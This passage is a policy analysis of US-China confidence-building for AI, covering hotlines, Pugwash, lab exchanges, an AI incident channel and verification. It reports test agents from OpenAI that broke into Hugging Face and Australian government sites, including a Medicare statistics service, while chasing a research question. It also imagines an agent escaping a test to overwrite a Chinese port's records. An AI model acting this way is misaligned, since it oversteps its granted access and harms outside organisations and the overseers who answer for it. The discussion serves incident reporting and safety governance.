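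### Unanswered calls and missing declarations

Washington and Beijing have had a presidential hotline since 1998. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for eleven days. In the first hours, American officials called their Chinese counterparts, but nobody answered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. By then the two ministries had a telephone link of their own, but China refused the call. China later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

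The equipment was not the problem in either case. Chinese officials may be unable to say anything in a crisis until their leaders have settled a position. Beijing also objects in principle to rules that make encounters safer, because they make it easier for American ships and aircraft to keep patrolling close to China. Some risk of collision may suit a government that wants the patrols to stop. The American and Soviet navies each had ships within the other's reach, so both gained from safer encounters. China has less to gain, and it can also use silence to show displeasure.

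The Biological Weapons Convention's confidence-building measures have failed more slowly. In 1986 the convention's members agreed to exchange yearly declarations on high-security laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks and similar matters, and in 1991 they extended the list. Fewer than half of the members took part each year until around the start of the 2020s, and those that didn't faced few consequences. The declarations were also weak evidence of compliance, since the Soviet Union submitted them in the late 1980s while running a large secret weapons programme. They have no routine check comparable to the Stockholm inspections.

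Even good rules do little to stop a government that has decided to attack. In February 2022 Ukraine invoked the Vienna Document, the successor to the Stockholm rules, to demand an explanation for the Russian troops around its borders. Russia gave none, which was itself a warning, and then invaded.

In the measures that worked, as with the launch notices, a government mostly explained something that it controlled and that its rival would see anyway. Negotiators had settled much of the content beforehand, down to the number of days and soldiers. The people who operated the measures did so regularly. A naval officer who met his counterpart every year, or a duty officer who sent notices every week, could pick up the telephone without a political decision. Among the measures in the table, the leaders' hotline depends most on political will, and hotlines of that sort are the ones China has declined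 to answer.

### Proposals for AI and their adoption

Researchers began adapting these measures to AI several years before governments took an interest. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote mainly about armed forces, fearing that militaries would field systems before they were reliable and that autonomous ships or aircraft would behave in ways neither side intended. Their best-known idea is an international autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the naval agreement of 1972, with rules for how uncrewed systems should behave near a rival's forces. They also suggested marking systems to show how autonomous they are, keeping them out of certain areas, promoting norms for testing, and reserving nuclear launch decisions for humans.

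OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop that focused more on general-purpose models and the companies that build them. Its proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), discuss hotlines, sharing information about incidents, published descriptions of models, labels that show where content came from, joint testing and exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations. Several of these need no government involvement. In a 2024 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Ioana Puscas examined which measures a large group of states could adopt for military AI. Many of those states have no leading developer and little military AI to disclose, so exchanging national policies and learning how others test their systems are more realistic first steps for them than a hotline.

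| Proposal | Source | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear use | Horowitz and Scharre | Biden and Xi made a political commitment in 2024 |
| Norms for testing military AI | Horowitz and Scharre | Dozens of states have endorsed an American-led declaration of 2023, but not China or Russia |
| An agreement on autonomous incidents | Horowitz and Scharre | Not adopted |
| Published descriptions of models | OpenAI and Berkeley | Common practice among leading companies |
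| A hotline | OpenAI and Berkeley | The United States and China agreed to one in September 2026 |
| Sharing information about incidents | OpenAI and Berkeley | Some domestic duties and voluntary disclosures, but no international system |
| Exchange of national policies | UNIDIR | Voluntary, partly through submissions to the United Nations |

Companies and friendly governments have adopted the measures that required little from a rival. The United States and China have produced only statements about human control and a promise to build a channel. The newest statement, the Shenzhen understanding that humans should take part in military decisions, resembles the red lines that Horowitz and Scharre wanted. But it gives no procedure for a Chinese captain to follow when an American drone boat comes too close, which the incidents agreement they proposed was meant to provide.

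### The US-China incident channel

Shortly before the two governments took up the idea, American and Chinese security experts published proposals for AI crises. They worried that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or begin a military cyber operation. Washington or Beijing might then have only minutes to judge whether the other government was responsible, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports that the experts wanted nuclear systems placed off limits, human control over consequential cyberattacks and a hotline for incidents with autonomous AI. It is unclear whether the experts influenced the American government.

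On 20 September 2026, a few days after the experts' proposals appeared, Bessent suggested an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The idea at this stage was for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The proposal left out export controls on chips, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leaving out export controls was probably wise, since a dispute over chips could have held up the channel indefinitely.

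By the end of that week, Trump and Xi had agreed to an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two nearly identical official versions of the agreement. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese State Council confirmed one for "AI incidents". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government did not use the term in its English text. The difference may be only a matter of taste, but many researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid sending an embarrassing message could argue that the channel did not cover an ordinary model.

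The word "incident" is a bigger problem, because neither government has publicly defined it. Berkowitz (2026) noted at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was unclear what would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The term could cover a company's agent accidentally breaking into a foreign network, a criminal using a stolen model to break into one, the theft of the model itself, or a test that reveals a dangerous new ability. The other side can already see some of these, but a government would normally keep others secret.

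*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation into a case from the spring of 2026 that is harder still to classify. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was misleading, but the American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The error was inside the American government, and no AI system had escaped or attacked anything, so China could have learned of the danger only when American forces approached. A channel might have helped if Washington had first used it to ask about the cargo, but an analyst who trusted the report would not have known there was an AI incident to raise.

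A separate military channel may also overlap with this one. At the September summit, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If one side's autonomous drone strayed into the other's airspace, officials would need to know which channel to use, or use both and keep their messages consistent.

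On 10 November, Bessent added that the wider dialogue was partly meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the channel would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel, what would trigger a message or what the recipient should do next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought cooperation might begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

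The Shenzhen summit did not visibly change this. Public accounts included no opening date, procedures or contact offices for the channel. As of early December 2026, the two governments have committed politically to establishing it, but neither has publicly said that it is operating. They may have settled more in private, as governments often do with security arrangements. The presidents' meeting in Miami in mid-December is the next obvious occasion for an announcement.

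Al-Sayed doubts that the nuclear centres are a good enough model for a channel about AI incidents, because private companies hold most of the information about them. The American government has little independent means of testing the companies' systems, and it learned of some of this year's break-ins only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed therefore calls such a channel pointless without regulation and corporate accountability. It's true that the channel would be poor at giving warnings without regulation, since a government can't pass on what companies have not told it. But a victim could still use it to ask questions. If China noticed an intrusion and asked about it, the White House could telephone the company that afternoon, even without a new law.

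### The AI agent incidents of 2026

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, often with access to a computer and the internet. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had broken into other organisations' networks during internal tests. One of OpenAI's cases, in July, involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI then searched its older records for other victims and in mid-August identified activity on four Australian government websites.

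The most serious case involved a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had given an unreleased model a harmless research question about spending on skin medicines. The model could not find the answer in public sources and gained access to non-public parts of the service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, shows that news of the breach took twelve weeks to reach the victim. The breach happened on 19 June, and OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed an address where members of the public report security faults, and nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The agency responsible for Medicare confirmed the fault on 15 September, and the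 Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable" (AFP, *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’*, 2026).

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and described the breach as a new kind of cyber incident. It promised to work with Australia on how developers and governments should identify and disclose such events. Australia is a close American ally and was not in a military crisis with the United States at the time, but a government that expected an attack would have interpreted the same twelve weeks very differently.

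### A hypothetical accident between rivals

Suppose an American company is testing an agent over a weekend. Its task is to find the cheapest way to ship a cargo, using public information. The agent leaves the test environment, enters the scheduling system of a container port in eastern China and overwrites some records. The cranes stop for nine hours. Nobody is hurt, but the Chinese navy also uses the port, and the two governments are in a dispute over Taiwan.

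The port's staff will probably notice first, because the cranes have stopped. The company may notice only when somebody reads the agent's records, which in the Medicare case took nearly eight weeks. To find out sooner, each government would have to require its developers in advance to monitor any test that could reach the internet, and to call a named office within hours if an agent gets out. A law that California passed in 2025 gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it put lives in imminent danger. But it covered loss of control of a model only if somebody died or suffered bodily injury, so a stopped port might well have fallen outside it. Victims also need a quick route to their own government, so that a report doesn't wait in a public inbox.

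If Chinese investigators traced an intrusion to rented servers in a third country, they would have several plausible explanations, including an American intelligence operation, a criminal using an American model, and a test that went wrong. Officials would probably begin with the one that fits what they already believe. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne, and an American official who found an intrusion from China might well begin with that explanation.

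The company could narrow the possibilities by supplying the server addresses, the times of the agent's actions and the task it was given. The port's staff could then check these against their own records without learning much about how the model works. This helps only if the company has kept the records and its government is willing to pass them on, so the agreement should cover both.

Even a perfect match would show only which agent did the damage, not whether somebody sent it on purpose. A government could stage an attack and blame an escaped test. As with other announcements that are easy to make falsely, careful wording can't fix this, but the government's behaviour can make its account somewhat more believable. An attacker would want to keep its access to the port, so it helps if the government shuts the agent down at once, explains how it got in and assists with repairs. A second or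 third claimed accident at a naval port would be harder to believe.

The American official who receives the company's call must then decide whether to tell China. "A threat to national security" is a poor threshold because it depends on what the port does for the Chinese navy, which the official may not know. The official may not know the extent of the damage either, and a threshold based on damage would have excluded the Australian cases, in which OpenAI reported no lasting harm. A better threshold would use facts the sender can observe, for instance that an agent entered a system in the other country without permission, or that the developer cannot say where it went.

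The Australian cases also show where such a rule is hard to apply. At one of the four sites, attempts to get past access controls failed, and at another it was unclear whether the information should have been public. If every failed attempt required an urgent message, officials would soon stop reading them. The two governments could reserve urgent messages for successful intrusions into an agreed list of sectors, such as power, transport, health and the armed forces, and report the rest in a monthly summary. The list could start short and grow, much as the notification threshold for military exercises fell from 25,000 troops at Helsinki to 13,000 at Stockholm. Nuclear command systems need a stricter rule that requires an urgent message even for a failed attempt.

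The message should be short. It might read: "An AI agent under test at an American company entered a scheduling system at your port at about 14:00 GMT on Saturday. The company has stopped it. The United States government did not order this. We do not yet know whether it reached other systems. We will write again within six hours." The two sides should agree beforehand on the message's fields and how to translate them. Experts in unofficial talks can work on the terms, and standards bodies can draft the form.

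Early messages will contain mistakes. In its first email to Australia, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, meaning passwords and similar keys. In a later statement, which Gibson reproduces, it listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. A rival could take a correction like this as a sign that the first message was a lie. Corrections would be less alarming if the reporting form separated confirmed facts from first impressions and senders had a duty to correct their reports.

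The other government must then reply quickly, even if it can say very little. After 2001 and 2023, the American side has reason to expect silence, so the agreement should let a duty officer in Beijing or Washington acknowledge a message without political approval within, say, an hour. It should also state that acknowledging a message does not mean accepting its explanation or any blame. In its first full reply, the government would say whether the activity had stopped and ask for whatever investigators still needed. The two governments should also decide whether to delay public statements for a day or two. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, and the Chinese government would find it harder to respond calmly if an American press release took it by surprise.

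The follow-up could take months. The sender would have to explain in writing what caused the incident and what the company had changed, and somebody would have to pay for nine hours of lost business. Governments may hesitate to send notices if each one counts as an admission of liability, so they should settle that question beforehand. Once a year, officials could review all the incidents together, as the two navies have done since 1972. They would need engineers from the companies present, or at least on call, because the officials will seldom know how an agent escaped.

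Much of this will take long negotiation, but testing the line can start sooner. Operators in Washington and Moscow have traditionally exchanged test messages on the hotline every hour, often passages from literature. American and Chinese duty officers could send each other a form about an imaginary port once a week. They could do this without agreeing on what an incident is, and within a month or two each side would know whether the other answers.

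## Unofficial dialogue between scientists

People outside government can start work on the definitions and forms that an incident channel needs before officials have permission to discuss them. In Track II dialogue, scientists, former officials and other experts talk without representing their governments. For example, an American and a Chinese professor might discuss how an AI agent could escape from a test. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials join them unofficially, so nothing they say commits their governments. Laboratory exchanges go further. Technical staff visit one another's sites and work on a shared problem, usually under rules that both governments have approved. Engineers from two AI companies might, for instance, build a more secure test environment together.

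Unofficial dialogues cannot bind a government, so they affect policy only if something from the meetings reaches people with power. Participants may bring home a new idea and persuade officials to adopt it. They may also learn how the other side reasons, which can correct a mistaken assumption even when nobody changes position. Some may later enter government themselves, as Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow did after attending a meeting with Soviet scientists in Moscow at the end of 1960. Within two months, Wiesner was President Kennedy's science adviser and Rostow his deputy national security adviser.

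### Pugwash and missile defence

The Moscow meeting was one of the Pugwash conferences, which grew out of a 1955 appeal by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists. The first took place in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, with 22 scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes the organisation as openly elitist. Its leaders invited people on personal recommendation and liked to include some with links to government, because they hoped to pass ideas quietly to officials. About 430 scientists had attended at least one conference by 1967.

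The best evidence of influence concerns anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which intercept incoming nuclear missiles. By the early 1960s, a number of American scientists had concluded that such defences were dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and one builds a defence that can stop 300. The other side can compensate by building 300 more, and will probably add extra in case the defence works better than expected. The defence also makes a crisis more dangerous. It could not stop all 1,000 warheads, but if its owner struck first and destroyed 800, it might stop the remaining 200. Both sides would know this, so each would have a reason to fire first.

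Soviet participants did not accept the argument at first. According to British Pugwash (2025), the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, argued at the January 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, that the Soviet Union should have missile defences. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2022), a case study that relies largely on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's research, reports that Millionshchikov had become more sympathetic to the argument by the end of that year. Two Americans who met him before and after the change attributed it to informal meetings in between.

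In those 1964 conversations the Americans also proposed a treaty to limit ABMs. In *Arms Control Physics*, von Hippel (1989) names Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, who led Soviet fusion research, as the scientists who helped persuade Moscow. The large conferences had introduced the scientists to one another, but a few days a year were not enough to change anyone's mind. Much of the persuasion took place in a smaller body, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty chaired its American side, and the physicist Richard Garwin recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that it sometimes met at the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

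The Soviet leadership took longer to persuade. In June 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put the case against missile defences to Premier Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it angrily. At a Pugwash conference the same year, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits while a Soviet military official opposed them, and political leaders learned of the disagreement. Soviet officials attended the study group's meeting that December. In 1968 Moscow agreed to negotiate, and in 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each side two defended sites, later reduced to one. Henry Kissinger, the chief American negotiator behind the scenes, had taken part in some of the study group's talks as a Harvard professor.

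### Did the scientists make the difference?

It is fairly clear that some Soviet scientists changed their minds, in large part because they met Americans. They could have read the argument for limits in American journals, where it was about American interests. At the meetings, people they had come to trust explained why limits would also be good for the Soviet Union.

The evidence that these scientists then changed their leaders' minds is much thinner. They had access, since some knew members of the leadership or worked under people who did, and Soviet officials later used the same arguments in public and in private. But no record has emerged of a conversation that changed a leader's mind. *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, a set of interview notes from Russian Peace and Democracy, reports that Evangelista had found less in the Soviet archives than one might hope. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson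 2019) mentions the private nature of the conferences as a further obstacle. The participants' own accounts also need caution. In a September 1972 report, Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with six agreements, including the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, but the International Security Studies Forum (ISSF) points out that the report was meant to justify continued state support for Pugwash.

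The rival explanation is that Soviet interests were enough. The leaders wanted an arms agreement with Washington to improve relations generally. Their own ABM projects were going badly, so they would give up little by accepting a limit. The US Senate had narrowly approved an American system in 1969, and Moscow had good reason to stop it before it grew. The idea had also reached the Kremlin by routes other than Pugwash. McNamara had presented it in person, and Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who was not in the Pugwash delegation, wrote to the leadership in July 1967 urging a moratorium on missile defences.

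Whether this explanation is enough depends on what Soviet leaders believed about the technology. If all their advisers thought missile defence hopeless, the leaders would probably have agreed to limits without any argument about stability. If some optimism remained, they needed another reason to give the weapons up, and the scientists supplied one. The case study treats these two possibilities as about equally likely. This implies roughly an even chance of a treaty without the scientists, which is hard to reconcile with the study's conclusion that Track II diplomacy can have "very large effects". The explanations overlap, however, because senior physicists were among the people best placed to tell the leaders that the technology was failing. The scientists probably made an agreement easier at a time when leaders already had other reasons to want one.

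The case gives less support to the claim that unofficial talks produce new ideas. The Americans had worked out their argument at home and passed it on at the meetings. There is also no sign that the two governments used Pugwash to tell each other about their ABM plans. According to Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb*, influence ran mostly from West to East because a few Soviet scientists could reach the leadership, while Western scientists had less political power than popular movements did.

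### Who may take part

The Soviet state chose its delegates, watched them and expected them to promote its foreign policy. According to Evangelista, one delegate was a KGB agent who may have reported directly to the leadership. The delegates had to show Western colleagues that they were interested in compromise without departing so far from the official line that they lost their place. Sakharov, by then a dissident, complained in a 1982 letter to Pugwash that the delegates behaved as "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine", as *Two Letters to the Pugwash* (2026) recounts.

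Sakharov was right that state control made the discussions less honest. But it also explains part of their influence, because Soviet leaders listened to people they had approved. By 1982 Sakharov could speak more freely than any delegate but had almost no chance of persuading the leadership. Someone planning a dialogue with an authoritarian state therefore has to accept participants who cannot say everything they think, and ask whether anyone in their government listens to them.

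Democratic governments also control which scientists attend. Cochran and Paine (1992) told a Senate committee that the US Department of Energy had kept scientists from its weapons laboratories away from workshops with Soviet experts on how to verify the dismantling of warheads. The department's reason was that the subject was not on the Bush administration's arms control agenda. It relented in mid-December 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, and let two weapons scientists travel to Ukraine. Cochran and Paine thought the delay had left the government badly prepared to secure thousands of Soviet warheads. They had a stake in the workshops, since they worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which helped run them and had earlier sponsored the 1986 project in which American and Soviet scientists monitored nuclear test sites. But the administration did need the scientists' expertise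 within weeks of letting them travel.

### Locks, cameras and barcodes

A government can also give a rival practical help with safety. Permissive action links are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States shared their basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too, so it was worth helping Moscow prevent one. The early locks were also simple enough to describe without revealing much about the weapons they protected. The strategist Thomas Schelling later remarked that a twelve-year-old told the idea could understand the mechanism within minutes.

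Chinese scientists asked for help with older locks in the early 1990s, and the United States refused. By then American locks were much more closely tied to the design of the warhead, and American scientists were unsure how to explain them without revealing something about the weapon. They had also worked little with Chinese scientists and didn't know what the Chinese already understood. Explaining the oldest locks would have revealed very little, so politics probably mattered more in their case. Any nuclear help for China was hard to defend in Washington after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

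Russia received more help. Under an agreement of December 1994, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together until 2005 on securing and dismantling warheads. One project was an automated Russian system for tracking the location and condition of weapons across a set of facilities, which was very sensitive because it had to connect to the warheads. The scientists knew one another from earlier projects, and the Americans found they could help by saying when a Russian approach would not work, without describing their own.

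The exchange with China was more modest. The State Department proposed it in July 1994, and its budget would have paid for only about two full-time staff. Committees in each government approved the topics beforehand. The American side checked visitors' backgrounds, decided which parts of a laboratory they could enter and briefed its own scientists on how to answer awkward questions. In 1997 and 1998, American specialists held workshops in Beijing on protecting stores of nuclear material. The two sides also built a model storage site together. The Americans supplied cameras, metal detectors, encrypted locks and a barcode system, and the Chinese supplied the building, the fences and the radiation monitors. They also wrote a glossary. The Chinese declined a proposed experiment on detecting nuclear tests, apparently because it might have helped the Americans calculate the size of past Chinese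 explosions.

The exchange ended because of an espionage scandal. In January 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, completed a report alleging that China had stolen American nuclear secrets with the help of scientific exchanges. Outside experts disputed many of the claims. Prosecutors charged a Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee, with 59 offences, and he was held for nine months before they dropped all but one of the charges. No good public evidence has appeared that the exchange leaked anything important. The next project, which would have improved security at a working Chinese fuel plant, never took place.

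The precautions seem to have protected the secrets, but the programme still ended once politicians suspected leaks. An AI exchange would face the same danger, probably sooner, because Washington already accuses Chinese companies of copying American models. Its organisers would need records that could show a hostile legislator exactly what each side had disclosed. They should also remember that Sig Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, thought exchanges with China were riskier than those with Russia because China's programme was less advanced and had more to learn from each visit.

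### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The nearest AI equivalent of Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings run by a non-profit, the Safe AI Forum. The best-known Western participants are the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The best-known Chinese participants include Andrew Yao, who like Bengio and Hinton has won the Turing Award, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Both are at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

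| Meeting | Main content of the statement |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Developers and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its developers |
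| Venice, September 2024 | States should prepare jointly for AI emergencies, require assurances of safety and fund research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should show that advanced systems are safe before deployment, and states should agree on red lines they can verify |

The participants are prominent, and at least one, Yao, has a connection to the top of the Chinese state. Xi wrote him a public letter in June 2024, although it was about his scientific career and teaching, not these meetings. The statements became somewhat more practical over time, moving from what AI must never do to how a government might check compliance. But they aren't binding, and American and Chinese scientists who sign the same sentence may still disagree about what counts as, for instance, an AI system improving itself. Developers already use AI for a growing share of their research, so somebody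 would have to define the red line on self-improvement very carefully before a government could enforce it.

It is difficult to trace any government decision to these meetings. Xi's call for AI to remain "always under human control", made at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, resembles the scientists' statements. But *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) shows that Chinese principles published in 2019, four years before the first dialogue, already said that AI should be secure and controllable. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) makes the smaller and more plausible claim that experts in these and other unofficial meetings have already discussed many of the technical questions the official dialogue will face, so the main obstacles are political.

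### The US-China expert dialogues

A longer-running series focuses on national security. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held 14 rounds of Track II talks on AI since October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). A retired American general, John Allen, and a former Chinese vice foreign minister, Fu Ying, led the early rounds. The two institutions have also published three reports on AI terminology, which the officials setting up the incident channel could use.

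These talks do not include enough of the people who build AI. Camp and Bachman cite a count by the consultancy Concordia AI of eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI between the two countries from 2022 to the spring of 2024. Only two focused on the safety of frontier AI, and most participants came from foreign policy or the armed forces. Camp and Bachman recommend adding engineers and scientists, including staff of American national laboratories. They work at one themselves, but the recommendation is sound because the talks need people who can explain how an AI accident could happen, as well as retired generals who can explain how an army would react to it.

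The most likely example of unofficial dialogue affecting policy is the understanding that Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons. Experts from both countries had been discussing military AI for five years by then. But the United States had already made this commitment with Britain and France in 2022, and an American official publicly urged China to do the same in May 2024. Official pressure is therefore enough to explain the understanding, although the experts may have helped Beijing see what it was agreeing to. A similar doubt applies to the experts' proposals for an incident channel.

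Pugwash had an advantage that these dialogues lack, because leading Soviet physicists worked for the state, understood the weapons and could reach the leadership. In AI, as Xiao observes, much of the knowledge is in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to act. A company researcher who attends may need permission from their employer's lawyers before saying anything useful, and may have no contact with the White House or the Chinese leadership.

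Personal contact is also declining. Pugwash began when American and Soviet scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy, and their contacts then multiplied. By contrast, Xiao reports that Chinese and American researchers now have fewer chances to meet and worry that attending a meeting could make later travel harder. Xiao is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that hosts the Brookings talks, and so has an interest in protecting such meetings. The proposed remedy, meeting online or in third countries, is cheap enough to try anyway.

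### Which safety topics can rivals share?

American and Chinese officials asked to approve a joint project will each want to know what the other country could learn from it. To help answer this, Bucknall and colleagues ask whether work on a topic would push forward the most advanced AI capabilities, help a rival catch up, reveal other sensitive information, or give a rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. They then rate four areas of research.

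| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival catch up | Reveals secrets | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols, such as safety standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
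| Evaluations of what models can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols suit this kind of dialogue best because writing them mostly means recording what both sides already know. The main danger is that a country or company will shape a standard to suit its own products. Verification research is also suitable, because checking a claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, does not improve the model. It can still reveal a data centre's security measures, and a rival that helped to build the checking device might know how to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

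Shared infrastructure is riskier because a cluster of chips that can run safety experiments can also run others. Evaluations can reveal specialist knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks, along with techniques for getting the best performance from a model.

The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements of what past projects leaked. They also cover only risks, so a topic can score well because it is unimportant. Some of the people involved favour cooperation from the start, since two of the co-authors work for the Safe AI Forum and Bengio is also a co-author. The four areas leave out most research on how to train a model to behave well, which is very important for preventing loss of control. Bucknall and colleagues illustrate part of the difficulty of sharing such research with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its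 answers. It can make a model both safer and more useful, so sharing an improvement would help a rival's products.

### An incident form and a hacking test

A common form for reporting AI incidents is about as safe a topic as rivals could choose. Drafting it would not make any model more capable or reveal any secrets. The only serious risk is that each government might try to define an incident to include its rival's accidents but exclude its own.

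Completed forms would be more sensitive than the blank one, though. If an American company explained how its agent escaped from a test, it might reveal a flaw in software that other companies still used, so it should wait to share the explanation until developers have fixed the flaw. The low rating is right for writing the protocol, but should be reassessed before anyone uses the protocol.

Suppose American and Chinese researchers want to jointly test whether a model can break into a power grid's control systems. A careless test would miss abilities that a determined attacker could bring out, so the testers must give the model good tools, several attempts and the best instructions they can devise. Researchers call this elicitation. The same techniques can improve a commercial product. For example, telling a model to think step by step raised its performance on many tasks, and the developers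 of some reasoning models now include that instruction by default.

This project carries every risk on the list. The side with the weaker elicitation technique would learn the better one. A realistic test would require details of how power grids are protected. A developer could use a score for hacking ability to check whether its attempts to build a cyberweapon were succeeding, and access to the rival's unreleased model would create chances to steal or tamper with it. The rating of "minimal to moderate" for helping a rival catch up is reasonable for evaluations as a whole but looks too low for this one. The less advanced side would gain more, as Hecker said of exchanges between nuclear scientists.

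The governments may still begin near this harder topic, because Bessent said in November that they would share methods of testing advanced models. They could reduce the risk by starting with tests of whether models invent facts or treat people unfairly, which reveal little of military value. They could also follow what the China specialist Matt Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country does its own safety work and they exchange selected lessons.

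To compare their tests of hacking ability, both sides could use one of the strong Chinese models that anyone can download, so neither would have to open an unreleased one. Each would apply its own techniques on an artificial network and report only the score. If the Americans scored 60% and the Chinese 35%, the Chinese would know that they were underestimating the model and should look for a better method. The Americans would not disclose their technique, but they would reveal that a better one exists. With the early nuclear locks, the idea was most of what there was to share.

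## Verification methods developed before a treaty exists

Verification is one of the safer research topics for rivals to share, and they can start on it long before they have a treaty. People often confuse it with monitoring, which is only part of it. Monitoring means collecting evidence, such as a seismometer's record of a tremor or a meter's record of a data centre's electricity use. Verification also includes judging whether that evidence is good enough. Better instruments improve monitoring, but a government still has to decide how much doubt it will accept.

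In 1958, scientists began designing a system to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Governments didn't finish negotiating a treaty that required such a system until 1996.

### The Geneva experts and the number of inspections

In July 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations of a nuclear test ban. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviet government thought the experts would settle the details of a ban that was certain to follow, while the US government wanted to know whether a ban was feasible.

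The experts soon agreed that they could detect tests in the air and the oceans. Underground tests were harder, because an earthquake can send out similar waves. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so every distant station should first record an upward movement. After an earthquake, some stations should first record a downward movement. If the signal is weak, background noise hides that first movement. The experts also had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear test, which the United States had carried out in Nevada the previous September.

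The size of the network depended on how small an explosion it had to identify. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, would take about 650 stations. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. In August the experts recommended a British compromise of about 170 land stations and ten ships, which was supposed to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the events it could not identify, between 20 and 100 a year. The experts did not settle who could order a visit.

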